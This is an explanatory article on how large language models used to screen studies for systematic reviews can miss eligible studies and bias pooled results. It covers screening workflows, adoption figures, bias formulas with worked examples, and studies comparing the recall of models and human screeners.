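# Selection Bias from Language Models That Screen Studies for Evidence Reviews

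## What does screening decide, and where do language models enter it?

A systematic review searches for all the research on a question, selects studies by rules fixed in advance, and summarises them. It is one kind of evidence synthesis. Others include scoping reviews, which map the research that exists on a subject, and meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of several studies into one estimate. Clinical guidelines, education policy and environmental policy all draw on this work.

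In screening, reviewers decide which search results meet the review's eligibility criteria. Each search result, or record, usually consists of a title, an abstract and bibliographic details. Since 2023, some teams have used large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, for part of this step. A model that makes mistakes will cause a review to miss some studies. If it makes more mistakes on some kinds of study than on others, it can also bias the review's findings.

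### One question, from protocol to result

A hypothetical review team wants to know whether tai chi classes reduce falls among people over 65 who live at home. The team first writes a protocol, a plan that fixes the eligibility criteria before anyone looks at the studies. It will include randomised trials that enrolled such people, gave one group at least twelve weeks of tai chi and the other none, and counted falls. The team then searches several bibliographic databases and trial registers, merges the results and deletes duplicates, which leaves 5,000 records.

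Reviewers then screen in two passes. In the first, they read only titles and abstracts and exclude studies that plainly fail the criteria, such as a trial of yoga, a survey of tai chi teachers, or a study set in nursing homes. In the second, they get the full text of every remaining study and check it against each criterion. If 50 trials remain, the reviewers extract data from them (how many people, how many falls, over what period), assess each trial's risk of bias, and synthesise the results, here with a meta-analysis.

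A false exclusion, in which a reviewer wrongly rejects an eligible study in the first pass, is much harder to correct than wrongly keeping a record. The rejected study normally drops out for good because nobody opens the paper, whereas a wrongly kept record takes some minutes to read at the full-text stage, where somebody will probably notice the mistake. Abstracts can also mislead reviewers by leaving out relevant outcomes. For example, a trial whose abstract reports only balance scores may also have counted falls, with the results in a table in the full text.

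For this reason, reviews traditionally use two screeners. *Selecting studies to include in the review*, a standard from Cochrane, the international network that produces many of the best-regarded health reviews, requires at least two people to decide independently whether each study is eligible. Cochrane reasons that a second person catches mistakes and limits the influence of any one person's biases. For the first pass over titles and abstracts, the standard treats double screening as desirable but not mandatory. If each screener misses one eligible study in ten, their mistakes are unrelated, and one vote is enough to keep a record, the pair will miss one in a hundred. But their mistakes may be related, since a vague abstract may well mislead both screeners.

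Double screening also takes a lot of time. Scotti, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, examined 2,271 reviews from Cochrane and two other publishers with high methodological standards, the Campbell Collaboration and the journal *Environmental Evidence*. About 92% of the reviews that screened without machine learning used two people at both stages. The average review screened 3,514 records in 2017 and 9,377 in 2024. A few very large reviews raise those averages, but the medians rose as well. At half a minute per record, each screener would spend 78 hours reading titles and abstracts for a review of the average 2024 size.

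### What a language model does with a record

A large language model is a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple connected units, trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* (Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) attributes its skill with context to attention, a mechanism that weighs how much each word in a passage matters to the others. Further training makes the model follow instructions in ordinary language, so a review team can state its criteria in plain words and get an answer about a record without supplying any examples.

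The most direct use is to have the model judge every record. The team writes a prompt that contains the tai chi criteria, adds one title and abstract, and asks for "include" or "exclude", perhaps with a reason. A script repeats this for all 5,000 records. The decisions can depend on the prompt's wording and the model's version and settings. *PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026), a proposed reporting framework for such reviews, adds that a model hosted by a company may change its behaviour after the review is published.

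A team can instead ask the model to score each record, then read the records most likely to be eligible first. If the team reads all 5,000, the ranking changes only the order of the work. If it stops at record 1,500, every eligible study ranked lower becomes a false exclusion, even though nobody read it.

Other teams replace one of the two human screeners with a model and have a person settle disagreements. This idea is older than language models. *Study protocol for evaluating automation of systematic review processes* (2026) cites earlier research on text mining as an alternative to double screening. How well the arrangement protects against missed studies depends on how often the person and the model miss the same ones.

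Finally, a model can do the searching, and some tools merge search and screening into one operation. *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (Adamidi, Chatzopoulos and Vergoulis, 2026) describes LITERAS, which has four components. One writes search strings for PubMed, the biomedical database. Another runs them and removes duplicates. A validation component filters and ranks the articles by relevance, recency, methodology and quality, and a critic starts another round if too few articles pass. RefAI, another system in the survey, ranks articles partly by citations and journal impact, so prestige affects its ranking by design.

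Teams used software to help with screening before language models, usually through active learning, in which the software learns from the team's own decisions. Reviewers label a first batch of records as relevant or irrelevant. An algorithm finds the word patterns that separate the two groups, scores the unread records, and gives the reviewers a new batch to label, which updates the scores. *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* (Abogunrin, Liu and Zerbini, 2026) found that teams then either screened all remaining records by hand or set a stopping rule, such as stopping after a certain number of irrelevant records in a row.

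An active-learning tool therefore starts with almost no information about tai chi, and its errors come largely from the labels the team gave it. Scotti and colleagues note that unrepresentative early examples can bias the tool. A language model needs no labels, but its decisions are shaped by its developers' training text, which the review team did not choose and usually cannot inspect. Harasgama and colleagues found 222 studies of AI tools for evidence synthesis in searches up to April 2025, and none directly compared a traditional machine-learning tool with one built on a language model.

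### How many reviews use these tools

A reliable count of reviews screened by language models is hard to find. Existing figures range from under 1% to 89%, mostly because they measure different things.

A survey of reviewers found much wider use of automation than published reviews report. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites the 2022 survey, in which 89% of respondents had used some automation tool, most often for screening, though they frequently abandoned the tools afterwards. Scotti and colleagues found that 121 of 2,271 published reviews, about 5%, explicitly reported using machine learning, 115 of them for screening. The share reporting machine learning had reached 12% by 2024. Another 37% of that year's reviews used software with optional machine-learning features but didn't make clear whether those features were used.

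The lowest figure for AI use comes from protocols, which describe what review teams plan to do. Fotovvat, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *REPORTING AI-ASSISTED METHODS IN PROSPERO-REGISTERED ONCOLOGY SLR PROTOCOLS*, searched PROSPERO, an international register of review protocols, for cancer reviews registered from 2020 to 2025. Only 374 of 52,867 protocols mentioned AI, although the yearly number rose from 13 to 174. Even this count may overstate AI use, because most of the mentions were of Rayyan and Covidence, screening platforms that a team can use with their AI features off. ChatGPT accounted for 9%.

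Language models account for a minority of these already small numbers. Abogunrin and colleagues identified 111 health reviews, published up to September 2025, that reported AI assistance. Title and abstract screening accounted for 88 of the 134 separate uses. The most common tool was ASReview, an active-learning program used in 24 reviews. OpenAI's models were used in eight, for a mixture of tasks. *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews with explicit AI disclosure* (Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues, 2026) covers 188 reviews with a formal AI statement. Three quarters of them reported using language models alone, 92% reported using AI only for writing, and two published their prompts. Because the sample included only reviews with such a statement, it cannot show how common AI use is among reviews in general.

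Research on the tools has moved faster than reported use of them. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, found 229 studies that tested language models on review tasks. Zabaleta and Lin analysed 888 papers on review automation and found that language models and commercial software had replaced custom-built classifiers as the main approach by mid-2025. Since 2023, 38.0% of the papers on commercial software had reported no evaluation, compared with 9.3% of the papers on language models. The two categories overlap because some commercial products, including DistillerSR, now use language models. If a review names only its software, readers may therefore be unsure what kind of tool did the screening.

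Some of the gap between the AI use that reviewers report in surveys and in published reviews is probably due to nondisclosure. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) examined 25,114 manuscripts submitted to BMJ Group journals between April and November 2024, after the publisher had made disclosure compulsory. Authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of them, while 50% to 76% of researchers in surveys say they use it. Authors mentioned using AI for literature searches in only 49 manuscripts. The sample included research papers of every kind, and most of the disclosed use was for polishing prose, so the gap does not carry over directly to screening. Still, it suggests that the low counts from published reviews are lower bounds on actual use.

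### Counting the errors

Return to the tai chi review and suppose that a model judges all 5,000 records, 50 of which describe eligible trials. A confusion matrix sets its decisions against the correct ones:

| | Eligible | Not eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model keeps | 45 | 792 | 837 |
| Model rejects | 5 | 4,158 | 4,163 |
| Total | 50 | 4,950 | 5,000 |

Recall, also known as sensitivity, is the share of eligible studies that screening keeps, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of ineligible records that it rejects, here 4,158 of 4,950, or 84%. The five trials in the lower left cell are the false exclusions. The 792 ineligible records in the upper right cell only add to the reading.

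Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, comes to 4,203 of 5,000, or 84%. That it matches the specificity is no coincidence. If *p* is the proportion of records that are eligible, then

accuracy = *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × specificity.

Here *p* is 0.01, so recall contributes at most one percentage point to accuracy. A program that rejected every record would lose all 50 eligible trials and still be 99% accurate. A program that kept half of the eligible trials and rejected 4,900 of the other records would ruin the review, yet its accuracy would be 98.5%, far above that of the model in the table.

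Real reviews are often this lopsided. Abogunrin and colleagues screened 11,872 records, read 694 full texts and found 103 eligible articles, under 1% of the records. But the proportion varies, so accuracy scores from different reviews are hard to compare. *Transforming literature screening* tested 18 language models on three reviews in which two human reviewers passed 185 of 4,662 records, 122 of 1,741, and 45 of 66 on to the full-text stage. Recall and specificity also have to be read together. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* (2026) reports a recall of 87.8% to 95.8% for AI-assisted screening and a specificity of 44.2% to 80.9%. On the tai chi records, that range of specificity would mean between about 950 and 2,760 needless full texts.

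### Three ways for a study to go missing

The matrix does not show which five trials the model missed, or how many trials never reached it. An eligible study can be absent from a review because the search did not find it. The database may not cover the journal, or the paper may use words that the query lacked. Abogunrin and colleagues found nine more eligible articles, 8% of their final total, by checking the reference lists of the articles they already had. A study can also be absent because a screener rejected it, in which case its record is still on file and someone can check the decision. Or the researchers may never have published it. If a team finds that tai chi made no difference to falls and does not publish the results, better screening cannot recover them.

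A screening model's recall falls when it rejects eligible studies, but not when the search fails to retrieve them. These two kinds of omission are harder to separate when a language model also runs the search, because the system may not record which studies it rejected. Without that record, an outsider cannot tell whether a missing study was rejected or never retrieved.

Any of these gaps can produce selection bias, which is distortion that arises because a study's chance of inclusion depends on something related to its result. If the five lost tai chi trials resemble the other 45, losing them makes the pooled estimate somewhat less precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it. But suppose all five were small trials in community centres, with abstracts in awkward English, and tai chi did little in any of them. The review would then overstate the benefit, even though the model was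 given no criterion about results and applied none. The next section shows formally when this happens and by how much.

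## When do missed studies change a review's answer?

The bias that missed studies cause in a pooled result depends on how many there are and how much their effects differ from those of the studies that screening keeps. A short formula combines these two factors, and it is simplest when the review gives every study equal weight.

### The bias of an equally weighted average

Take all the eligible studies that the search retrieved. Let *θ* be a study's effect, such as the reduction in falls that a tai chi trial measured, and let *S* be 1 if screening keeps the study and 0 if it rejects it. With perfect screening, the review would report the average effect across all eligible studies, E(*θ*). In practice it reports the average across the kept studies, which is the sum of *S* × *θ* divided by the sum of *S*. Dividing top and bottom by the number of eligible studies turns this into E(*Sθ*) / P(*S*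 = 1). The bias is the difference between the two averages:

bias = E(*Sθ*) / P(*S* = 1) − E(*θ*)

= [E(*Sθ*) − P(*S* = 1) × E(*θ*)] / P(*S* = 1)

= Cov(*S*, *θ*) / P(*S* = 1).

The covariance in the numerator is positive if screening tends to keep studies with larger effects and negative if it tends to keep studies with smaller ones. It was positive in the tai chi review, which lost five trials that showed little benefit. It is zero if the kept and rejected studies have the same average effect. The denominator, P(*S* = 1), is recall, the share of eligible studies that screening keeps, so a given covariance distorts the result more when recall is lower.

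Survey statisticians face the same problem when the people who answer a questionnaire differ from those who don't. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, give an equivalent formula that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*.

Here *ρ* is the correlation between being in the sample and the quantity of interest, *f* is the share of the population in the sample, and *σ* is the standard deviation of that quantity. In screening, *f* is recall and *σ* is the spread of effects across studies. For a fixed correlation, higher recall reduces the error, because the middle term falls from 0.65 at 70% recall to 0.33 at 90%. But two screeners with different recall may also have different correlations.

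A review team can't calculate *ρ* from the studies it kept, because *ρ* depends on effects in studies whose data nobody extracted. Kawano and colleagues make the same point about surveys, where estimating the correlation requires outside information or modelling assumptions.

### A worked example with 40 studies

Suppose 40 studies are eligible. Twenty have an effect of 0.40 and twenty have an effect of 0.10, so the true mean is 0.25. The table compares three screeners.

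| Recall for studies with effect 0.40 | Recall for studies with effect 0.10 | Studies kept | Overall recall | Mean effect | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 14 + 14 | 70% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 100% | 80% | 20 + 16 | 90% | 0.267 | +0.017 |
| 100% | 50% | 20 + 10 | 75% | 0.300 | +0.050 |

With 70% recall in both groups, the review loses 12 of its 40 studies and still gets the right mean. However, if the studies are equally precise, the confidence interval is about 20% wider than it would be with all 40. This is a standard result for missing data. *A Case Study of Nonresponse Bias Analysis In Educational Assessment Surveys* (2021) notes that in surveys, data missing completely at random increase the variance of an estimate but do not bias it. Any one random loss may still remove more high-effect studies than low-effect ones, but such imbalances have no consistent direction.

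When recall is 100% for large-effect studies and 80% for small-effect studies, the review loses only four studies, but all four have small effects. Dividing the covariance of 0.015 by the overall recall of 0.9 gives the bias of 0.017. When recall is 100% and 50%, the review overstates the mean by a fifth. In both cases, overall recall is higher than the unbiased screener's, but the bias is larger.

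With two groups of studies, the formula becomes

bias = *q*(1 − *q*) × (difference in recall) × (difference in effect) / overall recall,

where *q* is the share of eligible studies in one of the groups. If the groups have the same recall or the same average effect, there is no bias. A review can therefore tolerate very uneven screening if its studies all found much the same thing.

A biased screener with higher recall can still be the better choice if the studies are noisy enough. Suppose that each study in the example estimates its effect with a standard error of 0.1. The typical total error, which combines bias and chance, is then about 0.019 with 70% recall in both groups and 0.024 with recalls of 100% and 80%. If the standard errors are 0.3 instead, the total errors are about 0.057 and 0.053, so the biased screener does better because its eight extra studies help more than the bias hurts.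 Adding studies reduces chance error but not bias, so a large review with uneven recall can produce a precise but wrong estimate.

### How study weights alter the result

Most meta-analyses weight studies unequally, commonly by 1/*s*², where *s* is the study's standard error, so large, precise studies count for more. The same formula gives the shift from the result the review would have reached with every study if each study counts in proportion to its weight. Recall then becomes the share of total weight that screening keeps, and the covariance becomes a weighted covariance.

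The screener that missed four of the low-effect studies has an ordinary recall of 90% whatever those studies weigh, but their weight determines how much the result changes. If the four are small and each carries a quarter of the weight of any other study, the full review would have reported 0.262, and losing them moves the result by less than 0.005. If they are large and each carries four times the weight of any other study, the full review would have reported 0.215, and the result moves by 0.051.

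In a random-effects meta-analysis, which allows the true effect to vary between studies, missed studies can change the weights of the studies that remain. Each weight is 1/(*s*² + *τ*²), where *τ*² is the variance between studies' true effects, and the team usually estimates *τ*² from the studies it has. Missed studies can also hide differences between studies' effects, because if screening lost all 20 low-effect studies in the example, the other 20 would all show an effect of 0.40.

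Although recall can't reveal the actual bias, it does limit how bad the bias can be. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models*, describe a worst-case limit that the statisticians John Copas and Dan Jackson devised for studies that never reach publication. For equally precise studies, the largest possible bias is

*σ* × *φ*(*z*) / *p*.

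Here *p* is the share of studies kept, *σ* is the standard deviation of the studies' results, *z* is the value with a share *p* of the area under a standard normal curve to its left, and *φ*(*z*) is the height of the curve at *z*. If true effects have a standard deviation of 0.15 and each study has a standard error of 0.1, *σ* is 0.18. The limit is then 0.090 at 70% recall, 0.035 at 90% and 0.020 at 95%.

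The limit assumes normally distributed results. When studies differ in precision, it also assumes that more precise ones are at least as likely to be included. The second assumption is often reasonable for journals, but we have no particular reason to expect a screening model to favour precise studies. Hu and colleagues show that some standard models of publication bias violate this assumption too, and they propose a method that covers more cases.

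### Tests that recalculate the results

Evaluations of screening tools seldom measure how missed studies would have affected the review. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) examined 29 papers on generative AI for screening and found that most reported recall. Five claimed to measure workload savings, but none of them accounted for the consequences of missed studies.

Kusa, Zuccon and colleagues proposed judging a screening tool by the results its selections would produce (*Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation*, 2023). Their method repeats a review's meta-analyses using only the studies the tool keeps, then compares the new results with the originals. It measures how much each pooled effect changes and how far the new estimate falls outside the original confidence interval. It also records whether the new estimate is too high or too low, whether it favours the other treatment, and whether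 enough data remain to calculate it.

A hypothetical review in the paper shows that tools with the same recall can give very different answers. The review's five studies give a pooled risk ratio of 2.65, meaning that the event was 2.65 times as likely in the treated group as in the control group. A tool that finds only the largest study has 20% recall and gets nearly the same ratio, 2.63. Tools that find only one of the other studies also have 20% recall, but one gets 27.00 and another gets 0.52, which reverses the direction of the effect.

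Kusa and colleagues removed publications at random from 32 Cochrane reviews, which reported 824 outcomes in total, and averaged the results over 20 random draws. Removing one publication per review left average recall at 92% and changed 38 outcomes, or 4.6%. Removing five cut recall to 63% and changed 24% of outcomes. Any difference beyond rounding counted as a change, so some changes were trivial, but with five publications removed, about 80 of the 200 changed outcomes had no studies left. Because the removal was random, the test shows how fragile reviews are to lost studies in general, but not what would happen with a tool that tends to miss one kind of study.

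The paper also scored 74 rankings from older automated screening methods. Ordering them by how much they changed the reviews' results, instead of by a standard retrieval score, changed the position of every ranking except the best. This scoring method can't guide a live review because the team would need to know the full result first.

An earlier simulation was more reassuring. Norman, Leeflang and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy*, ran an active-learning tool on 48 Cochrane reviews of medical tests and repeated 400 meta-analyses. When screening stopped early, the tool found about 70% of the relevant studies on average, but the average error in the tests' estimated accuracy was only 1.3%. Some meta-analyses did worse, by as much as 8 percentage points, even under a cautious stopping rule.

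The two simulations conflict less than they seem to. Norman and colleagues excluded meta-analyses with fewer than three studies in PubMed, which were 954 of the 1,354 in their data. In the Cochrane reviews that Kusa and colleagues used, about half of the outcomes depended on only one or two studies, and such outcomes are the easiest to change or lose. Size mattered even among the meta-analyses that Norman and colleagues kept. The last study to enter moved the estimate by up to 16 percentage points in meta-analyses with at least five studies, but by no more than 2 points in those with at least 20.

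Research on retracted trials, though not about screening, also suggests that smaller reviews are more sensitive to losing studies. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) removed retracted trials from 3,902 published meta-analyses. The pooled effect changed direction in 8.4% of them and gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0%. These changes were more common in meta-analyses with fewer studies. Retracted trials often contain suspect data, so these rates are weak evidence of how often screening errors would have the same effect.

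### What happened when tools missed real studies

In *Decoding semi-automated title-abstract screening*, Gates, Gates and colleagues (2020) examined the studies that a screening tool missed. They replayed the screening of ten completed systematic reviews with Abstrackr, an active-learning program. After Abstrackr was trained, usually on 200 records, a senior reviewer read only the records it predicted to be relevant. A second person checked everything that the senior reviewer or the program had rejected. This arrangement missed zero to three of the studies in each final report (0% to 14%).

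Five reviews lost studies. Three of them contained meta-analyses that compared two treatments, but in two of those three reviews, the missing study was not in any of these meta-analyses. The third review, on antipsychotic drugs for children and young people, lost three studies. One was a trial that appeared in eight meta-analyses, and Gates and colleagues repeated all eight without it. In seven, the statistical significance of the result did not change. In the eighth, the drugs' effect on compulsions in autistic children shrank from −1.53 (95% confidence interval −2.92 to −0.15) to −1.17 (−2.70 to 0.36), which is no longer statistically significant. Removing the trial shrank the estimate by nearly a quarter and widened the interval by about a tenth.

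One changed result out of eight is too little evidence to estimate a rate, especially since all eight depended on the same missing trial. Abstrackr also isn't a language model, and a person checked its rejections.

*Artificial Intelligence in Systematic Reviews*, a November 2025 conference abstract by Bishop, Sanderson and colleagues from the York Health Economics Consortium, compared full-text screening decisions by the AI reviewer in the program EasySLR with human decisions in three completed reviews. The AI wrongly excluded 13, 2 and 14 records, of which 17 were primary publications, the main reports of studies. The researchers judged that 12 of the 17 could have affected the reviews' results. Their reasons were that a publication might cover a place or patient group that no other study covered, report an outcome or time point that the others lacked, or conflict with the other findings.

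Twelve of 17 is a high proportion, and errors at this stage are harder to catch because no screening step follows. But the test was small, and the York team judged potential impact without reporting recalculated results. The abstract also doesn't give the number of eligible records the AI kept, so readers can't calculate its recall.

Studies that human reviewers miss can also change a review's results. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes otto-SR, a workflow that uses language models to screen studies and extract data. For 12 Cochrane reviews, it found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviewers had found 64. After people checked its output, the pooled effect became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. The workflow also updated the reviews and re-extracted the data, so missed studies may not explain all three changes.

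### When the review doesn't pool its studies

Many reviews never calculate an average. Their studies may measure different things, or the review may aim to find out what research exists. The covariance formula doesn't apply to these reviews, but a false exclusion can still do harm.

Another study missed in the antipsychotics review was a large cohort study that linked the drugs to a higher risk of type 2 diabetes. It was the only study in the review with data on that outcome, and it wasn't in any meta-analysis, so repeating the meta-analyses couldn't show the effect of missing it. Readers of a review without it would have found no evidence on diabetes and might have taken that as reassurance.

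Missing the only study of a population does similar damage. If the only tai chi trial in people with Parkinson's disease is wrongly screened out, the review will report a gap, and a funder may pay for a trial that somebody has already done. Missing a study that disagrees with the rest makes the evidence look more consistent than it is. If nine trials found a benefit and a tenth did not, reviewers would normally discuss why the tenth differed, but they can't do that if it was screened out.

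Equal recall across groups does not prevent these losses. If *k* studies address a point, and screening finds each one independently with probability *r*, the chance of losing all of them is (1 − *r*)^*k*. At 90% recall, that is 10% for a point with one study, 1% for two and 0.1% for three. At that recall, a review with twelve outcomes that each depend on a different single study would have a 72% chance of losing at least one. Skewed recall makes the problem worse where studies are already scarce. If recall is 50%, a point with two studies has a 25% chance of losing both.

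### Are most missed studies redundant?

Defenders of faster screening argue that most missed studies would have added little, and they are often right. In *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools*, Waffenschmidt, Sieben and colleagues (2023) had people screen alone 33 times for German health technology assessments. The screeners missed 29 studies. Other sources, such as reference lists and trial registers, would have supplied 24 of them, and the other five did not change any conclusions. *The art and science of study identification* compares two reviews that each omitted studies and concludes that the omissions probably didn't change either review's results. However, it notes that even a study that agrees with the rest adds statistical power.

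Similar evidence comes from rapid reviews, which save time by searching less. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* estimated, on optimistic assumptions, that searching only PubMed would change 15.9% of pooled effects by 5% or more and change statistical significance in 5.4% of cases. Norman and colleagues report that, in earlier research on PubMed-only searches, the changes favoured the control as often as the treatment. They also cite a study of shortened searches in which conclusions changed in 36% of randomly sampled reviews, but in 11% of those with at least ten studies. The most common change was a loss of confidence.

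A review that includes many similar studies is therefore well protected against missed ones, as long as no missed study carries much weight or covers something unique, and the losses are unrelated to the effects the studies found. Recovering missed studies from other sources also helps, but it may favour some studies over others. In *The semi-automation of title and abstract screening*, checking cited references recovered 10 of 17 wrongly excluded studies, but this method can't recover a study that nobody has cited.

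The defence that missed studies are redundant is weakest when a team considers them one at a time. In the 40-study example, losing one low-effect study moves the mean from 0.250 to 0.254, and 19 similar studies remain, so each of the four missed studies looks redundant on its own. Losing all four moves the mean to 0.267, because each loss raises it.

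## Which eligible studies do language models and people miss?

Human screeners also miss eligible studies, so a model's recall is hard to interpret without a human figure for comparison. The best human figure comes from a randomised trial, *Single reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent relevant studies* (2020). Its 280 participants worked on Cochrane Crowd, an online platform where volunteers classify research records. Each received 100 abstracts from either a drug review or a public health review, and the researchers compared the participants' 24,942 decisions with those of the published reviews.

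A single screener had a recall of 86.6% (95% confidence interval 80.6% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 79.2%. Two screeners had a recall of 97.5% (95.1% to 98.8%) and a specificity of 68.7%. If two people's mistakes were unrelated, a pair would miss about 1.8% of eligible studies. The pairs missed 2.5%, which may mean that some abstracts mislead most readers, but the margin of error is too wide to be sure.

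Individual screeners vary widely. Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues (2019), in *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, gathered 23 screenings, each done by one person. The median screening missed 5% of the eligible studies, but one reviewer missed 11 of 19 in a single review. Experienced reviewers missed a median of 3% and less experienced ones 13%, although the comparison covers only nine people. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* covered 24 mostly paediatric reviews, and letting one reviewer exclude records lost an average of 8.6% of the eligible ones. Cochrane Crowd screened 10,198 records for *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety* and kept 109 of the 123 eligible studies, or 89%. A model with a recall of 85% to 90% therefore does about as well as one typical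 person and much worse than two.

### Which studies people reject by mistake

Until recently there was little research on this question. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* (Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2022) found only three relevant studies, none of which formally tested what predicts a false exclusion. In one, a team using double screening missed 11 of 134 eligible publications (8%) because their titles and abstracts were uninformative. In another, reviewers reading full texts missed 6 of 53 articles in languages other than English (11%). Without a matching figure for English articles, this doesn't show that language affected the miss rate.

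*Characteristics of studies falsely excluded during single-reviewer abstract screening* (Affengruber, Emprechtinger and colleagues, 2026) analysed 924 decisions about 73 eligible studies.

| Eligible studies | Wrongly excluded | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract gives enough information about the study | 6.0% | 4.4–8.3% |
| Abstract gives too little information | 18.4% | 14.6–22.8% |
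| Abstract reports the study design adequately | 9.4% | 7.3–11.5% |
| Abstract reports the design inadequately | 15.4% | 10.3–20.6% |
| Nonrandomised controlled trials | 6.7% | 1.2–29.8% |
| Randomised controlled trials | 9.3% | 7.5–11.7% |
| Interrupted time series | 12.7% | 7.0–21.8% |

The clearest difference is that the error rate is three times as high for uninformative abstracts as for informative ones. The differences between the three designs in the table are small compared with their margins of error. Affengruber and colleagues give a confidence interval of 12.7% to 28.8% for the design with the highest error rate.

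An earlier analysis of about 1,000 decisions from the Cochrane Crowd trial also linked false exclusions to study design. In *Risk factors for abstracts falsely excluded during single-reviewer screening*, Affengruber, Emprechtinger and colleagues (2023) trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict false exclusions. Study design and the journal's SCImago rank, a citation-based measure of prestige, were the best predictors. The risk was higher for cross-sectional studies (which observe people at one point in time), controlled before-after studies, and papers in journals with a rank of 2.29 or lower. The screener's native language, expertise and experience were the weakest predictors, which seems at odds with the gap Waffenschmidt and colleagues found between experienced and inexperienced reviewers.

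There is less evidence on whether a study's country affects its chance of being missed. In 2026, Affengruber and colleagues examined the country where studies were conducted, but they recommended only clearer abstracts and better training and support for reviewers. The 2023 results include no country effect.

These predictors probably overlap. A before-after study in a low-ranked journal may also have a poor abstract, so the journal result doesn't show that screeners reacted to the journal's name. The trial's abstracts came from just two reviews, and only randomised trials were eligible for the drug review. Some of the apparent difference between designs could therefore be due to topic.

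### How models compare with people

*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on the 23 reviews in one issue of the Cochrane Library. Three researchers and all six models screened the same 800 records. The researchers found 72% to 78% of the eligible studies, while GPT-4o found 91%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 76%. Those three models each had a specificity of about 90% or more. GPT-3.5 found every eligible study but also kept 61% of the ineligible records.

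The team then ran five of the models on about 120,000 records from the full searches. Recall ranged from 76% to 100%, but at most one in ten of the records a model kept was eligible. In the smaller test, reviews that were hard for people also tended to be hard for models, but human recall accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in model recall.

The newest models in these tests are OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking and Google's Gemini 3 Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) ran them in March 2026 for *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*. They were reviewing research on how people find meaning in one another's gaze. Studies on this subject are hard to screen because some mention eye tracking without examining social meaning, while others examine social meaning under a different name. After a first pass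 over titles, 1,131 records remained. The review lead screened all of them, four student assistants divided them up, and the models made seven complete passes. Full-text reading later confirmed 316 eligible records.

| Screener | Records kept | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Review lead | 42.2% | 82.9% |
| Four assistants, each with a share | 45.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4, files of about 100 records | 43.6% | 82.6% |
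| GPT-5.4, the same procedure repeated | 45.0% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4, ten records at a time | 44.5% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4, all records at once | 34.6% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1, files of about 100 records | 56.7% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3, files of about 100 records | 63.1% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3, all records at once | 59.0% | 66.1% |

GPT-5.4 matched the people when it received about 100 records per conversation, but it missed a third of the eligible studies when it received all the records at once. Gemini 3 showed a similar drop. The experiment wasn't designed to isolate the effect of batch size, but it shows that readers can infer little about a model's recall from its name alone.

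All of these recall figures are probably too high. The team sought the full text of a record only if at least one of four screeners kept it: the lead, the assistants, the first GPT-5.4 run or the Gemini 3 run on smaller files. An eligible study that all four missed isn't counted. The comparison may also favour the human screeners, because the review lead made the final eligibility decisions alone.

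### Strict readings of the criteria

Models wrongly exclude some studies because they apply the criteria more literally than people do. *Accuracy of Large Language Models for Literature Screening in Thoracic Surgery* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the screening for six meta-analyses of lung surgery. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet screened independently, and Gemini 1.5 Pro settled their disagreements. Measured against human decisions, the models had 73% recall and 99% specificity for titles and abstracts, and 87% recall for full texts. At the full-text stage they found 97 of 113 eligible papers, and half of the 16 they missed came from one review.

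When the researchers read the missed papers, they found that the models were more likely to exclude a paper when the criteria were complex. A small mismatch with the criteria was often enough to exclude it. Human reviewers are usually more lenient at first and keep a paper if they are unsure.

The researchers then relaxed the criteria, asked the models to reason step by step, and kept any paper that a model accepted in at least one of three runs. Recall for full texts rose from 87% to 98% (95% confidence interval 74% to 100%). This is encouraging, but they had revised the prompts after studying the errors on these same papers. They also made all three changes at once, so it's unclear how much the relaxed criteria contributed.

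*Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (Adam, Abosabie and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of criteria on a much larger scale, using 515 prompts on four medical reviews with three open-weight models from 2024 (two sizes of Llama 3 and Mistral Large 2407). Titles and abstracts had separate runs, for a total of 12,360. Mean recall was 83.6% and mean specificity 36.6%.

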